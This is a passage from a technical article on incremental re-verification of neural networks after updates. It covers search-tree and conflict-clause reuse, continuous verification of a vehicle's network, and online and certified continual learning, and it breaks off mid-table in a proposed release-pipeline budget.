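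Such rules resemble the conflict clauses that Elsaleh and colleagues reuse when the network stays the same. After an update, the rules need more care than an old tree, because a wrong rule can cause a false proof. In Swisa and Katz's example from the first section, the second neuron is inactive whenever the first is. Suppose an update adds 0.1 to the second neuron's input. At x1 = x2 = 0, the first neuron's input is still 0 but the second's is now 0.1, so the rule is false. A verifier using it could discard a region that contains a counterexample. The verifier therefore has to check each rule against the new weights, which may take up some of the time that the rules save.

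### Would the gains persist on a GPU?

IVAN's speedups are relative to verifiers that run on a CPU and are slow to compute each bound. On a GPU, an additional subproblem often adds almost no time, since α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

No one appears to have published a test of tree reuse on top of such a verifier. α,β-CROWN was one of the verifiers Zhang and colleagues compared with Olive, but it ran without the old tree, so the comparison cannot show how much the tree would help it.

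The benefit would probably be minor for small trees. A balanced tree with 256 leaves has 511 nodes, which is at the upper end of the sizes in Olive's benchmark. A fresh search needs nine rounds to build this tree, while a search that starts at the leaves can bound all 256 in one round. If each round takes 0.1 seconds, this saves only 0.8 seconds, much less than α,β-CROWN's start-up time of about six seconds.

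For large trees, the GPU is full in most rounds, so the time again depends on the number of subproblems. With a million leaves and 4,096 subproblems per batch, a fresh search needs at least 490 batches, and a search from the old leaves needs about 245. Reusing the leaves therefore gives at most a twofold speedup here too. Removing useless splits could save more time, just as on a CPU. With the old tree, β-CROWN could also skip the trial bounds it computes to choose its splits.

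A developer who still uses a verifier based on linear programming (LP) would probably save more time by switching to a GPU verifier than by reusing the search tree. The GPU verifier β-CROWN was at least 20 times as fast as the LP-based BaBSR on CIFAR-10 classifiers, while IVAN's best overall speedup over a similar baseline on an image classifier was 4.4 times. This comparison is rough because the queries and hardware differed.

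A GPU verifier such as β-CROWN could also reuse its slopes α and multipliers β, which IVAN's baseline does not have. β-CROWN spends much of its time adjusting these values for each subproblem. The old values would still give sound bounds for the new network, so the verifier would have to adjust them further only at leaves where the resulting bound was too weak.

Storing the α values for a tree with a million leaves would take more than 350 GB of memory, at the rate of about 1.5 GB per 4,096 subproblems that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured on a small digit classifier. The tree itself takes far less memory, because recording a split requires only the position of one neuron.

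## Learned conflicts: reusing results when the question changes and the network does not

Verifiers often answer a series of related queries about a single network. To find the largest radius at which an image keeps its label, for example, a verifier checks one radius after another. It normally starts each search from scratch, even though earlier searches have ruled out many combinations of neuron phases. Elsaleh and colleagues store these combinations and pass them on to later queries. Some of the old results are still valid because the weights stay the same, so the verifier can use them directly, whereas IVAN and Olive have to bound every old leaf again after the weights change.

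### Conflict clauses and refinement

A conflict clause is a set of neuron phases that no counterexample to a query can have at the same time. When a verifier proves a leaf of the search tree, the phases fixed on the way to that leaf form such a clause. The idea comes from propositional logic (SAT) solvers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer used conflict clauses within single queries in their verifier NeuralSAT (*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2023).

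To carry clauses from one query to another, Elsaleh and colleagues define refinement. A query refines an earlier one if both concern the same network and the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs each lie within those of the earlier query.

Every clause from the earlier query is valid for its refinement. The earlier query allows the input of any counterexample to the refinement and forbids its output, so that input is a counterexample to the earlier query too. The old clause already established that no such counterexample has all the phases in the clause.

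The small network from the first section, with the property f ≤ 2.5, shows which clauses arise. Let x1 now range from −1 to 1.4, and x2 from −1 to 1 as before. The property is violated, because f is 2.8 at x1 = 1.4 and x2 = 0. Suppose the verifier bounds the other leaves before it finds this counterexample:

| Phases fixed | Upper bound on f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First inactive | 2.4 | proved, becomes a clause |
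| First active, second inactive | 2.4 | proved, becomes a clause |
| Both active | 2.8 | counterexample found |

The next query limits x1 to at most 1, which is the original query from the first section. By the first clause, any counterexample must have the first neuron active, and by the second clause, the second neuron must then be active too. Only that case remains, and a single bound, f = 2·x1 ≤ 2, proves the property, whereas a search from scratch needs five bounds.

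Other changes to the first query show when a clause stops being valid. The table follows the clause "first active, second inactive".

| Change to the first query | Refinement? | Is the clause still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at most 1 | yes | yes |
| Property f ≤ 3 | yes | yes |
| Property f ≤ 1.5 | no | no: x1 = 0.8, x2 = 1 gives f = 1.8 |
| x2 up to 2 | no | no: x1 = 1, x2 = 2 gives f = 3 |
| First output weight raised to 1.3 | no | no: x1 = 0.95, x2 = 1 gives f ≈ 2.54 |

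If the verifier proves the first query, all its refinements also hold and no further search is needed. Inherited clauses are therefore useful only if the earlier query was violated or timed out. The verifier must also have proved some leaves before it stopped. If it found the counterexample at the root, it has no clauses to pass on.

### How the verifier uses the clauses

Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to Marabou, but it would work with any branch-and-bound verifier. It has five steps:

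1. The verifier gives each query a number and stores the query's clauses under it.
2. The program that issues a new query lists the earlier queries that the new one refines, and the verifier loads their clauses into the SAT solver CaDiCaL.
3. At each node of the search tree, the SAT solver compares the phases fixed so far with the clauses. If they contradict each other, the verifier discards the node without bounding it.
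4. Otherwise, the SAT solver works out which other phases must follow, and the verifier fixes those as well.
5. When the verifier rules out a subproblem itself, it stores the phases as a new clause.

The SAT solver checks only combinations of active and inactive neurons, without using the weights or input values. This usually takes far less time than computing a bound.

A wrong clause can cause a false proof, so the list of earlier queries must contain only queries that the new one refines. Rounding errors are another risk, because a clause from a wrongly proved leaf would carry the error into every later query that inherits it. One safeguard is to store a checkable proof with each clause, as *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does within single queries.

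### Finding the robustness radius

Elsaleh and colleagues first tested the method by computing robustness radii for 1,000 handwritten digits, using a fully connected network with two layers of 256 neurons. For each image, the program narrows the upper and lower limits on the smallest radius at which the label can change until they are at most 0.001 apart.

Reusing clauses reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. The program found the radius within the time limit for 185 images, compared with 160 without reuse. It didn't solve the other 815, so reuse helps with moderately difficult queries but doesn't make this task practical for most images.

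The verifier recorded about 107 clauses per image, but inherited clauses let it discard a node or infer a phase only 8.2 times. Even a few of these steps can save a lot of time if they occur near the root, where each can remove a large part of the tree.

Binary search limits how many clauses a query can inherit. Suppose the true radius lies between 0 and 0.08, and the program searches within 0.04 and finds a counterexample. The clauses from that query hold for all smaller radii. The program then tries 0.02 and proves the property there. Its next query, at 0.03, can use the clauses from 0.04 but not those from 0.02, because the larger region contains inputs that the proof at 0.02 did not cover.

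No later query can use the clauses from radius 0.02, because the program only tries larger radii from then on. The same is true after every successful proof, so the clauses from the most complete searches go unused.

Timeouts are a better source of clauses, because the verifier may have ruled out many subproblems before it stopped. If the query at the midpoint of the current interval times out, the program next tries the radius a quarter of the way up the interval, and that query can inherit the clauses. If it times out too, the program tries the radius three quarters of the way up, but that query can't inherit clauses from either of the earlier two.

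Testing radii from largest to smallest would let each query reuse the conflicts learned in all earlier ones, but it would take many more queries than binary search. In the example, testing in steps of 0.001 could take up to 80 queries, while binary search reaches the same precision in about seven.

### Splitting the input region

Input splitting avoids this problem because each part lies inside the region it came from. When a query times out, the program halves the widest input range, and both halves inherit all the clauses from the unfinished run. The two halves can't use each other's clauses because neither region contains the other. In Marabou's Split-and-Conquer algorithm, by contrast, later runs reuse nothing from a run that timed out.

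The test queries came from a neural controller that steers one spacecraft towards another for docking. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes how to train a second network as a certificate that the spacecraft will reach its target and avoid unsafe states. A verifier searches for states where the certificate's conditions fail, and the developers add those states to the training data and retrain the certificate. One training run produced 680 queries.

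Elsaleh and colleagues started with a limit of five seconds per query and multiplied it by 1.5 after each split. They left out 189 queries that Marabou solved without splitting, because there was no second query to reuse the clauses. On the remaining 491, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. All 491 finished within the overall limit of 1,200 seconds, compared with 489 without reuse. Even if the average counts each of the two timeouts as 1,200 seconds, they account for only about 5 of the 40 seconds saved.

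The 189 easy queries, of 680 in all, could not benefit, but leaving them out barely affects the overall speedup. Each took at most five seconds, so together they add no more than 945 seconds to each total. The total for all 680 queries would fall from about 42,200 to 22,500 seconds, a speedup of 1.88.

### Minimal explanations

The third task was to explain a classifier's decision by finding a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee.

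Elsaleh and colleagues adapted the binary search from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). Their program lets a group of features vary and uses the verifier to check whether the label can change. If the label can't change, those features are unnecessary and the program leaves them free. If it can, or if the query times out, the program tries a smaller group.

Freeing a smaller group of features leaves more of them fixed and shrinks the input region, so the new query refines the failed one and can reuse its clauses. After a successful proof, the program frees more features, which adds new inputs to the region, so the clauses from that proof don't carry over.

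Elsaleh and colleagues started with 1,000 images of traffic signs but evaluated only 70, because the other 930 produced no clauses that a later query could use. The final explanations were almost the same size, averaging 844.2 features with reuse and 848.5 without. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, probably because recording clauses takes time. After that, the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner.

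The selection matters much more here than in the spacecraft test. If reuse makes no difference for the other 930 images, the average explanation over all 1,000 shrinks by only about 0.3 features. The faster progress is also limited to 7% of the images. A developer explaining a typical set of images would therefore see little benefit on this network.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents another method, FaVeX, which can reuse work even when the input region grows. FaVeX often frees one more feature at a time, which enlarges the region. Like IVAN, it starts each search at the leaves of an earlier tree and bounds them again, so it does not rely on old results that may no longer be valid. It discards the leaves if there are too many. It also discards them after a timeout when it is testing features one by one, because the next query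 would probably time out too.

On small fully connected networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as earlier methods. Only part of this speedup came from reusing leaves. In several of the tests FaVeX reused no leaves, and most of the gain in those tests came from a faster search for counterexamples.

### Making clauses shorter

Elsaleh and colleagues store clauses without removing unnecessary phases. In the small network, the first phase in the clause "first active, second inactive" is unnecessary, because with x1 up to 1.4, f is at most 2.4 whenever the second neuron is inactive. The shorter clause "second inactive" rules out two of the four phase combinations instead of one.

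Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that a clause listing every split on the path to a leaf can't rule out anything else in the same tree, because every other branch differs from that path in at least one phase. Such a clause can help in a new tree that splits neurons in a different order, but a shorter clause applies to more branches. Their method, BICCOS, drops the splits that improved the bound least and checks whether the remaining phases are still enough for a proof. PICID instead examines the proof of each leaf and keeps only the phases that the proof used.

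In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for rules before the search begins. The verifier tries both phases of every unstable neuron and records which other phases each one forces. If one phase in a clause follows from the others, the verifier can remove that phase.

They tested this within single queries, using versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learned clauses. On ACAS Xu, Marabou proved 124 properties instead of 99 within 20 minutes per query. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 97 instead of 95. The average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time per proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. Clause reuse between queries, like tree reuse, might therefore save less time on a GPU than on a CPU.

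Davis and Wu suggest carrying their rules from one query to the next. Some could be reused more widely than ordinary conflict clauses. In Swisa and Katz's example, the second neuron is inactive whenever the first is. A rule like this holds for any property of the same network, as long as the input region does not grow.

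## Continuous verification of a vehicle's network: proving that the old result still holds

The clauses that Elsaleh and colleagues pass from one query to the next are valid only if the input region does not grow. For a network that steers a car, the region tends to grow because the car keeps encountering scenes its developers did not foresee. The developers then fine-tune the network on these scenes, which changes its weights. Either change invalidates the original proof.

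*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which a small calculation shows that the old result still holds. Chih-Hong Cheng worked for the car-parts supplier DENSO in Germany and Rongjie Yan for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their work was part of FOCETA, a European research project that, according to the EU's project database CORDIS, aimed to avoid complete re-verification.

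### What the developer keeps from the first proof

A network f with n layers applies the functions g1 to gn in turn. Cheng and Yan assume that a verifier has proved that every input in a region D_in leads to an output in a safe set D_out, and that the developer has kept at least one of three things:

- **Layer ranges** S1 to Sn, which limit the values of every layer.
- **A simplified network** with fewer neurons, whose outputs over D_in include all those of f.
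- **A Lipschitz constant** ℓ, which limits how fast the output can change: |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ℓ·|a − b| for any two inputs a and b.

Layer 1 maps every allowed input into the range S1, each later layer maps all of the previous layer's range into its own, and the last range, Sn, lies inside D_out. Every value in S2 therefore leads to a safe output, as does every value in a FANC or FastCert template.

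### When the input region grows

Suppose the weights stay the same and the region grows from D_in to D_new. The property still holds if

g2(g1(x)) ∈ S2 for every x in D_new

The verifier has to analyse only the first two layers. Repeating the original bound propagation would usually give a range larger than S2, but an exact method may show that the range still fits inside S2, because S2 was probably wider than necessary.

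Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), ReLU(−2·x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). A neuron in the second layer adds twice the first value and twice the second, subtracts the third and applies ReLU. Interval arithmetic limits this neuron's output to between 0 and 12. If both inputs may rise to 1.1, the upper limit becomes 12.4, which is outside the stored range. Mixed integer programming finds that the true maximum is only 6.2, so the output is still within the stored range.

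If the check at layer 2 fails, the verifier can compute new ranges layer by layer. As soon as a layer maps its new range into the old range of the next layer, the rest of the old proof applies.

The Lipschitz test needs no new analysis of the layers. Let κ be the largest distance from any new input to the nearest old one. The output for a new input can then differ from some old output by at most ℓκ, so the property holds if

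Sn, widened by ℓκ in every direction, still lies inside D_out

In Cheng and Yan's example, both inputs originally range from 1 to 2 and later from 0.99 to 2.01. The new corners are about 0.014 from the old region, and Cheng and Yan round this distance up to κ = 0.02. With ℓ = 100, the output can move by at most ℓκ = 2. The stored output range of 1 to 8 therefore widens to −1 to 10, which is still inside the safe range of −10 to 10.

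The difficulty is finding a small enough ℓ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard bound for ReLU networks:

ℓ ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖Wn‖

Each factor is the most that one layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product is quick to compute but usually far too large, because it assumes every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0, but both factors are √2 and their product is 2.

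Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) point out in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Their method bounds the constant only over a limited input region, where many neurons cannot change phase, and its computing time grows linearly with the number of layers. On small regions, its bounds are close to the exact value. A local constant is enough for the test if the enlarged region is a box and the constant covers all of it.

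### When the weights change

After fine-tuning, every layer may compute something different, so the verifier has to check the whole chain of ranges with the new layers g1′ to gn′:

- g1′(x) ∈ S1 for every allowed input x
- g′(i+1)(s) ∈ S(i+1) for every s in Si, for each layer up to n − 1
- gn′(s) ∈ D_out for every s in S(n−1)

If the input region has also grown, the first check uses the new region. Each check involves only one layer and none depends on another's result, so n processors can run them all at once. Together they then take only as long as the slowest check.

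Checking one layer at a time is strict because each layer must map its entire stored range into the next stored range, including combinations of values that no input produces. The verifier can skip some ranges instead. With six layers, it might keep only S2 and S4, which leaves three checks of two layers each. These checks each take longer but are more likely to succeed.

The developer can also reuse an earlier safety proof about a simplified network. That proof covers the fine-tuned network if the simplified network's outputs over D_in still include all of the fine-tuned network's outputs. If the region has grown too, the developer must show that the simplified network remains safe over the larger region, for example with the Lipschitz test.

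### Why a failed condition proves nothing

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test does not prove that the network exceeds its limit. The small network from the first section has a largest output of 2, a limit of 2.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 2. If both input ranges grow by 0.2 at each end, the new corners are 0.28 from the old region. The Lipschitz bound on the output is then 2 + 2 × 0.28 = 2.56, so the test fails, although the true maximum is 2.4. If the ranges grow by 0.3 instead, the test also fails, but the network does exceed the limit, reaching 2.6.

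If one layer fails the check, the verifier may not have to start again. It can enlarge that layer's range and compute the resulting ranges in later layers until one fits within the old range for its layer. If none fits, the verifier still has to check whether any input can produce the additional values. In the worst case, the first layer's range fails and the verifier has to repeat the whole proof.

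Exact solvers have an additional problem when the region grows. A mixed integer programming solver encodes neuron phases as variables z1, z2 and so on, which must be 0 or 1, but it first allows them to be fractions. It then adds cuts, which are inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but no valid whole-number solution. In Swisa and Katz's example, two neurons receive 2·x1 and x1 − x2. The second can be active only if the first is, so z2 ≤ z1 is a valid cut.

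Now suppose x2, which was previously at least 0, can be as low as −0.5. At x1 = −0.2 and x2 = −0.5, the first neuron receives −0.4 and the second 0.3, so z1 is 0 and z2 is 1. The old cut excludes this solution, so a solver that kept the cut could miss a counterexample there. Cheng and Yan therefore leave the reuse of exact solvers' work as an open problem.

### The scaled-vehicle experiment

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of layer ranges on a 1/10-scale car that followed a lane on a race track. Its network took a 224 × 224-pixel camera image and returned a number between 0 and 1 for the horizontal position of the point to drive towards.

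Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional ones, because verification tools could not handle the whole network. The input region was the range of values entering these layers across the dataset, plus a margin. While the car drove, a monitor recorded values outside this range, which they used to define the enlarged region. To test changed weights, they fine-tuned the later layers repeatedly and left the convolutional layers fixed.

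The verifier was ReluVal, which splits the input region. The table shows each new check's speedup over the original verification, calculated from the shares of the original time that Cheng and Yan report.

| Case | Speedup, larger input region | Speedup, changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 139 | 24 |
| 3 | 625 | 21 |
| 4 | 75 | 12 |

Cheng and Yan attribute the lowest speedup, 2.7, to the short running time of the original verification in that case. For changed weights, they divided the network into two parts and counted only the time for the slower one, since both can run in parallel. The total computation could therefore be almost twice what they counted.

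Every check succeeded, so the experiment does not show how often developers would have to fall back on full verification. If a check takes 5% as long as full verification and succeeds in half of cases, the average time is 5% + 50% = 55% of that for full verification. If the check never succeeds, it adds 5%. Das and colleagues found the same risk with templates, which slow verification down when too few queries match.

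The proof also does not cover the convolutional layers. It applies to a new image only if their outputs are within the verified ranges, so the car still needs the monitor. Cheng and Yan did not measure the Lipschitz test or the simplified network.

### Checking again at every time step

Some networks change while in use. For example, a robot might adapt its predictions to the person it works with. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) proposes verifying such a network at every time step, before anything relies on its output. Each query then needs to cover only the current inputs and weights, but it must be answered quickly.

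Their verifier splits the input region into pieces and bounds the outputs for each. They speed it up in three ways.

Branch management starts from the pieces of the previous step, much as IVAN and Olive start from an old search tree. If the weights are unchanged, pieces that have not grown keep their results. Suppose the verifier had split the range from −5 to 3 at −1. If the range grows to −6 to 3, only the left piece needs a new bound. After a weight change, every piece needs a new bound, but the verifier can reuse the old splits. If the old pieces no longer work well, it splits the region again from scratch.

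With perturbation tolerance, the verifier proves slightly more than the current step requires. It can widen a piece from [−5, −1] to [−6, 0] and then accept any later piece inside that range without computing a new bound. It can also use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the inputs may drift, which for the small network is (2.5 − 2) / 2 = 0.25.

To handle changing weights, Wei and Liu replace each weight with an interval and verify all the resulting networks together. If both output weights of the small network can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, its output is at most 2.2. The update to 1.1 in the section on IVAN would then need no further proof, but an update to 1.3 would, because it falls outside the interval.

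Incremental computation applies when only the last layer changes. The verifier stores the ranges that enter this layer and recomputes only what follows.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts human motion from nine inputs, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, over 100 time steps. They also tested an image classifier. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Task and change | From scratch | Old pieces | With tolerance | With stored ranges too | Total speedup |
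|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, inputs | 11.2 | 2.4 | 0.95 | – | 12 |
| Motion, all weights | 11.6 | 3.9 | 0.43 | – | 27 |
| Motion, last layer only | 11.4 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 94 |
| Image, inputs | 64.0 | 36.9 | – | – | 1.7 |
| Image, all weights | 74.8 | 24.3 | 7.8 | – | 9.6 |

The "up to 100×" speedup in Wei and Liu's abstract comes from the case where only the last layer changed. In the other four cases, the speedup ranged from 1.7× to 27×, and it was lowest for an image that became darker at each step. There, the classifier was not robust on some pieces, and input tolerance works only for pieces that the verifier has already proved safe.

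The changes were also very small. In the motion task, the limit on one input rose by 0.001 per step, and the weights of any layer changed by about 0.0005. The gains shrank when Wei and Liu made the changes larger.

The fastest runs also did not prove the whole property. When weights changed in the motion task, the new methods were faster and the proved pieces still covered about 94% of the input region on average, the same as without them. On at least some steps, however, the result was still "unknown". When the inputs drifted, enlarging the pieces lowered the coverage from almost 100% to 97%.

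### Restricting the update instead

The methods so far leave training alone and test afterwards whether the old result has survived. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, instead change the training so that the result is more likely to survive. For each proved property, they store a certificate, which consists of a range for every neuron. Training then involves four measures:

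1. The developer adds up to ten random inputs from each property's input region to the new training data, labelled by the old network.
2. A penalty discourages changes that move neurons outside their stored ranges on relevant inputs.
3. If a certificate fails, the verifier tries to prove the property again. If that fails too, the program adjusts the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.
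4. If no bias works, the program widens some of the ranges as far as the property allows and tries again.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between 1 and 3 and its stored range is 0 to 5. Any bias between −1 and 2 keeps the neuron inside the range, and the program sets the bias to the midpoint, 0.5. If the stored range were 0 to 1.5, no bias would work, because the sum varies by 2 and the range is only 1.5 wide.

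The table shows how many properties still held after retraining and how accurate the retrained networks were. The last two columns give results for retraining that also used 20% of the original data. The Census network predicts income, and its properties require that a person's gender does not affect the prediction.

| Networks | Properties | Ordinary | Certified | Ordinary, old data | Certified, old data |
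|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 kept, 89.3% | 42 kept, 89.4% | 42 kept, 90.8% | 42 kept, 90.7% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 kept, 46.9% | 25 kept, 74.7% | 23 kept, 93.0% | 25 kept, 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 kept, 37.0% | 25 kept, 33.0% | 4 kept, 46.8% | 25 kept, 39.8% |
| Census | 10 | 10 kept, 81.9% | 10 kept, 82.6% | 10 kept, 84.1% | 10 kept, 84.1% |

The loss of accuracy was negligible except on CIFAR-10, where certified training with old data preserved 21 more properties but lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. In a separate test, Pham and Sun introduced the CIFAR-10 classes in five groups. By the end, the accuracy gap had grown to 12 points (33.8% compared with 45.8%).

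The added inputs alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Only one ACAS Xu network needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. A developer could therefore try the added inputs first and verify the network afterwards as usual.

Pham and Sun report training times, which rose by about 5% on CIFAR-10 with old data, but they do not report how much verification time they saved. The saving was probably small, because they used DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, on small networks. Losing seven points of accuracy to avoid 25 such queries would be hard to justify. The loss is easier to justify if a full proof takes days, or if the property must hold and repairing the network afterwards would be difficult.

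Certified continual learning still has to check the certificates after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing a safe interval for every weight before the update. The method resembles Wei and Liu's interval network, but training has to keep each weight inside its interval. If the safe interval for a weight is 0.9 to 1.1 and training would move it to 1.3, the program sets it to 1.1. Later updates need no verification, whatever data or training method the developer uses.

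The guarantee is weaker than those above, because it concerns average accuracy on a task rather than every input in a region. It also depends on a sample of test data. For N test examples and a permitted error probability β, the certified accuracy must exceed the required accuracy by

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points.

The intervals can also prevent the network from learning. On handwritten digits, a network restricted to the largest intervals the program could find reached only 20% accuracy on a new task. When the program used some data from the new task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73% on average, with wide variation between runs. In deep networks, the early layers may hardly be able to change, because the bounds from interval arithmetic become looser with every layer. For their larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm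 and colleagues updated only the final layer.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that choose actions. The method lists every state in which some action is unsafe and computes weight intervals within which the network always chooses a safe action in those states. Because the list is complete, the guarantee does not depend on a sample of states. The paper tests the method only in small grid worlds, where such a list is easy to make.

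## A re-verification step in a model release pipeline

Companies that use machine learning in their products retrain their models repeatedly. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the set of practices and tools that automate training, testing, release and monitoring. It builds on DevOps, in which developers test and release small software changes automatically. *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) says that MLOps adds continuous training, in which the pipeline retrains a model whenever the model needs it. Monitoring usually triggers the retraining. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) explains that an update starts when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example because the incoming data has drifted.

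The obvious place to verify an updated network is between testing and release, but no company or laboratory appears to have published a description of a pipeline that formally verifies every update. The nearest example is the scaled-vehicle study by Cheng and Yan, who call it an initial experiment in a lab setting. Some companies may verify updates without writing about it.

What follows is therefore a proposed design. It combines methods from the earlier sections, and no one has tested it as a whole.

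### Writing the properties in a standard format

The developer first writes every property into a file and keeps the files under version control, so that nobody can weaken a property without leaving a trace. The two standard formats are ONNX, an open format that stores a network as a graph of operations, and VNN-LIB, which the annual competition uses for verification queries. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025).

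After a line with the version number, the query for the small network from the first section would read:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line describes a violation, so the property holds if no input satisfies all five conditions. The file gives the shape and number type of the inputs and outputs but does not name an ONNX file. The pipeline supplies the ONNX file separately, so it can reuse the same query for every update. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that queries also remain valid when a developer exports the network again and the names inside the ONNX file change. Queries about hidden layers are an exception, because they refer to a point in the network by its ONNX name.

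Local robustness means that every input near x0 gets the same label as x0. If an update makes the network misclassify x0, and the query takes its label from the new network's output, the verifier could prove that the network robustly mistakes a stop sign for something else. The query file should therefore specify the correct label.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to use incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 has a grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. It also defines a standard command-line interface, so a pipeline can switch verifiers or run several on the same query without separate code for each. Many verifiers do not support version 2.0 yet, and Daggitt offered to help their developers upgrade.

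Other tools can connect a pipeline to a verifier. CAISAR is a single front end for several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. NNV, which runs in MATLAB, reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files. MATLAB also has an interface to α,β-CROWN.

ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. In 2024, a working group began writing one for safety-related uses, but Roy and colleagues report that the group had not announced a release date as of 2026.

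### What to store with each answer

The pipeline identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. For each query, the record would contain:

| Stored item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the network and query files | tie the answer to exact weights and an exact property |
| Verifier version, settings and hardware | find answers that a later bug report calls into question |
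| Answer and running time | plan the next run and apply the timeout policy |
| Counterexample, if there is one | try it on the next version |
| Search tree, templates, layer ranges or conflict clauses | speed up the next run |

If the hashes, verifier and settings all match an earlier record, the pipeline can use the stored answer without running the verifier again. If the verifier's developers fix a bug that caused false proofs, as happened with the verifier that Troxell and colleagues tested, the model's developer can look up every proof from the faulty version and repeat it.

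Roy and colleagues stress that a verification task should record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes omit. With VNN-LIB 2.0, recording the hashes of the network and query files is enough, because the query file contains its own version number and the verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file.

A hash of the whole file is stricter than necessary. If a developer exports the same network again with different internal names, the hash changes even though the network still computes the same function. A second hash that leaves out the names would prevent a needless verification run.

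Stored conflict clauses and answers need more protection than search trees, because a wrong clause or a falsified answer can let an unsafe network pass verification, while a damaged search tree can only slow IVAN down. The pipeline should therefore restrict who can write these records and occasionally repeat a few stored proofs from scratch.

### From cheap checks to a full run

When a new version of the network arrives, the pipeline would process each query in this order:

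1. It runs the new network on stored counterexamples and then searches for new ones with a standard attack.
2. It tests whether the old proof still applies, for example by checking that each layer's values stay within the stored ranges.
3. It starts incremental verification from the stored tree or templates.
4. If that does not finish within its time limit, it starts a full run from scratch.

A counterexample at any step blocks the release. The attack comes first because it needs little computation and finds most of the counterexamples that a complete verifier would find. Before blocking a release, the pipeline should test the counterexample in the software that will run the released model, since rounding can make a counterexample appear on one machine and not on another.

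Developers may decide to accept a violation, as Katz and colleagues did with property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks. The pipeline would then need a list of accepted violations, with a reason and a responsible person for each. Otherwise, the same query would block every release, and people would soon ignore the warning.

Steps 2 and 3 waste time when they fail, so the pipeline should record how often each one succeeds and skip it for queries or types of update where it rarely succeeds.

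### Timeouts

Blocking a release whenever a query times out is the safest rule, but it would stop all releases if some queries have never finished on any version of the model. Ignoring timeouts would exempt the queries that are hardest to prove.

A compromise is to decide by the earlier answer:

| Earlier answer | Action after a timeout on the new version |
|---|---|
| Property holds | run again with a longer limit or another verifier; block the release until a proof succeeds or a named person approves an exception |
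| Timeout | allow the release if the attack and ordinary tests find no violation; list the property as unproved |
| Property violated, repair attempted | block the release, because nothing confirms that the repair worked |
| None, because the property is new | block the release until the developer has decided whether it needs a proof |

Each release's verification results should be compared with those of a fixed reference version rather than those of the previous release. If the policy allows each release to lose 2% of the previous release's proofs, 20 compliant releases could leave only about two thirds of the original proofs (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

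The developer also has to choose the time limit and the rules for exceptions before the run. Otherwise, someone who sees a timeout the day before a release could shrink ε until the proof succeeds, which would prove a weaker property under the same name.

A verifier that splits the input region can still report which parts it has proved if it times out. The developer could then release the network for those parts only, with a monitor that switches to a simpler system whenever an input falls outside them.

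### An invented budget

Suppose a network has 1,000 queries, of which 900 take 20 seconds each on one GPU and 100 take an hour each. The easy queries need 5 GPU-hours and the hard ones 100, for a total of 105 GPU-hours, or 13.1 hours on eight GPUs. The table shows how different improvements change these figures. It uses a speedup of 2.4, the average that Ugare and colleagues reported for IVAN on image classifiers.

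| Improvement | GPU-hours | Hours on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 13.1 |
| Easy queries 2.4 times as fast | 102.1 | 12.8 |
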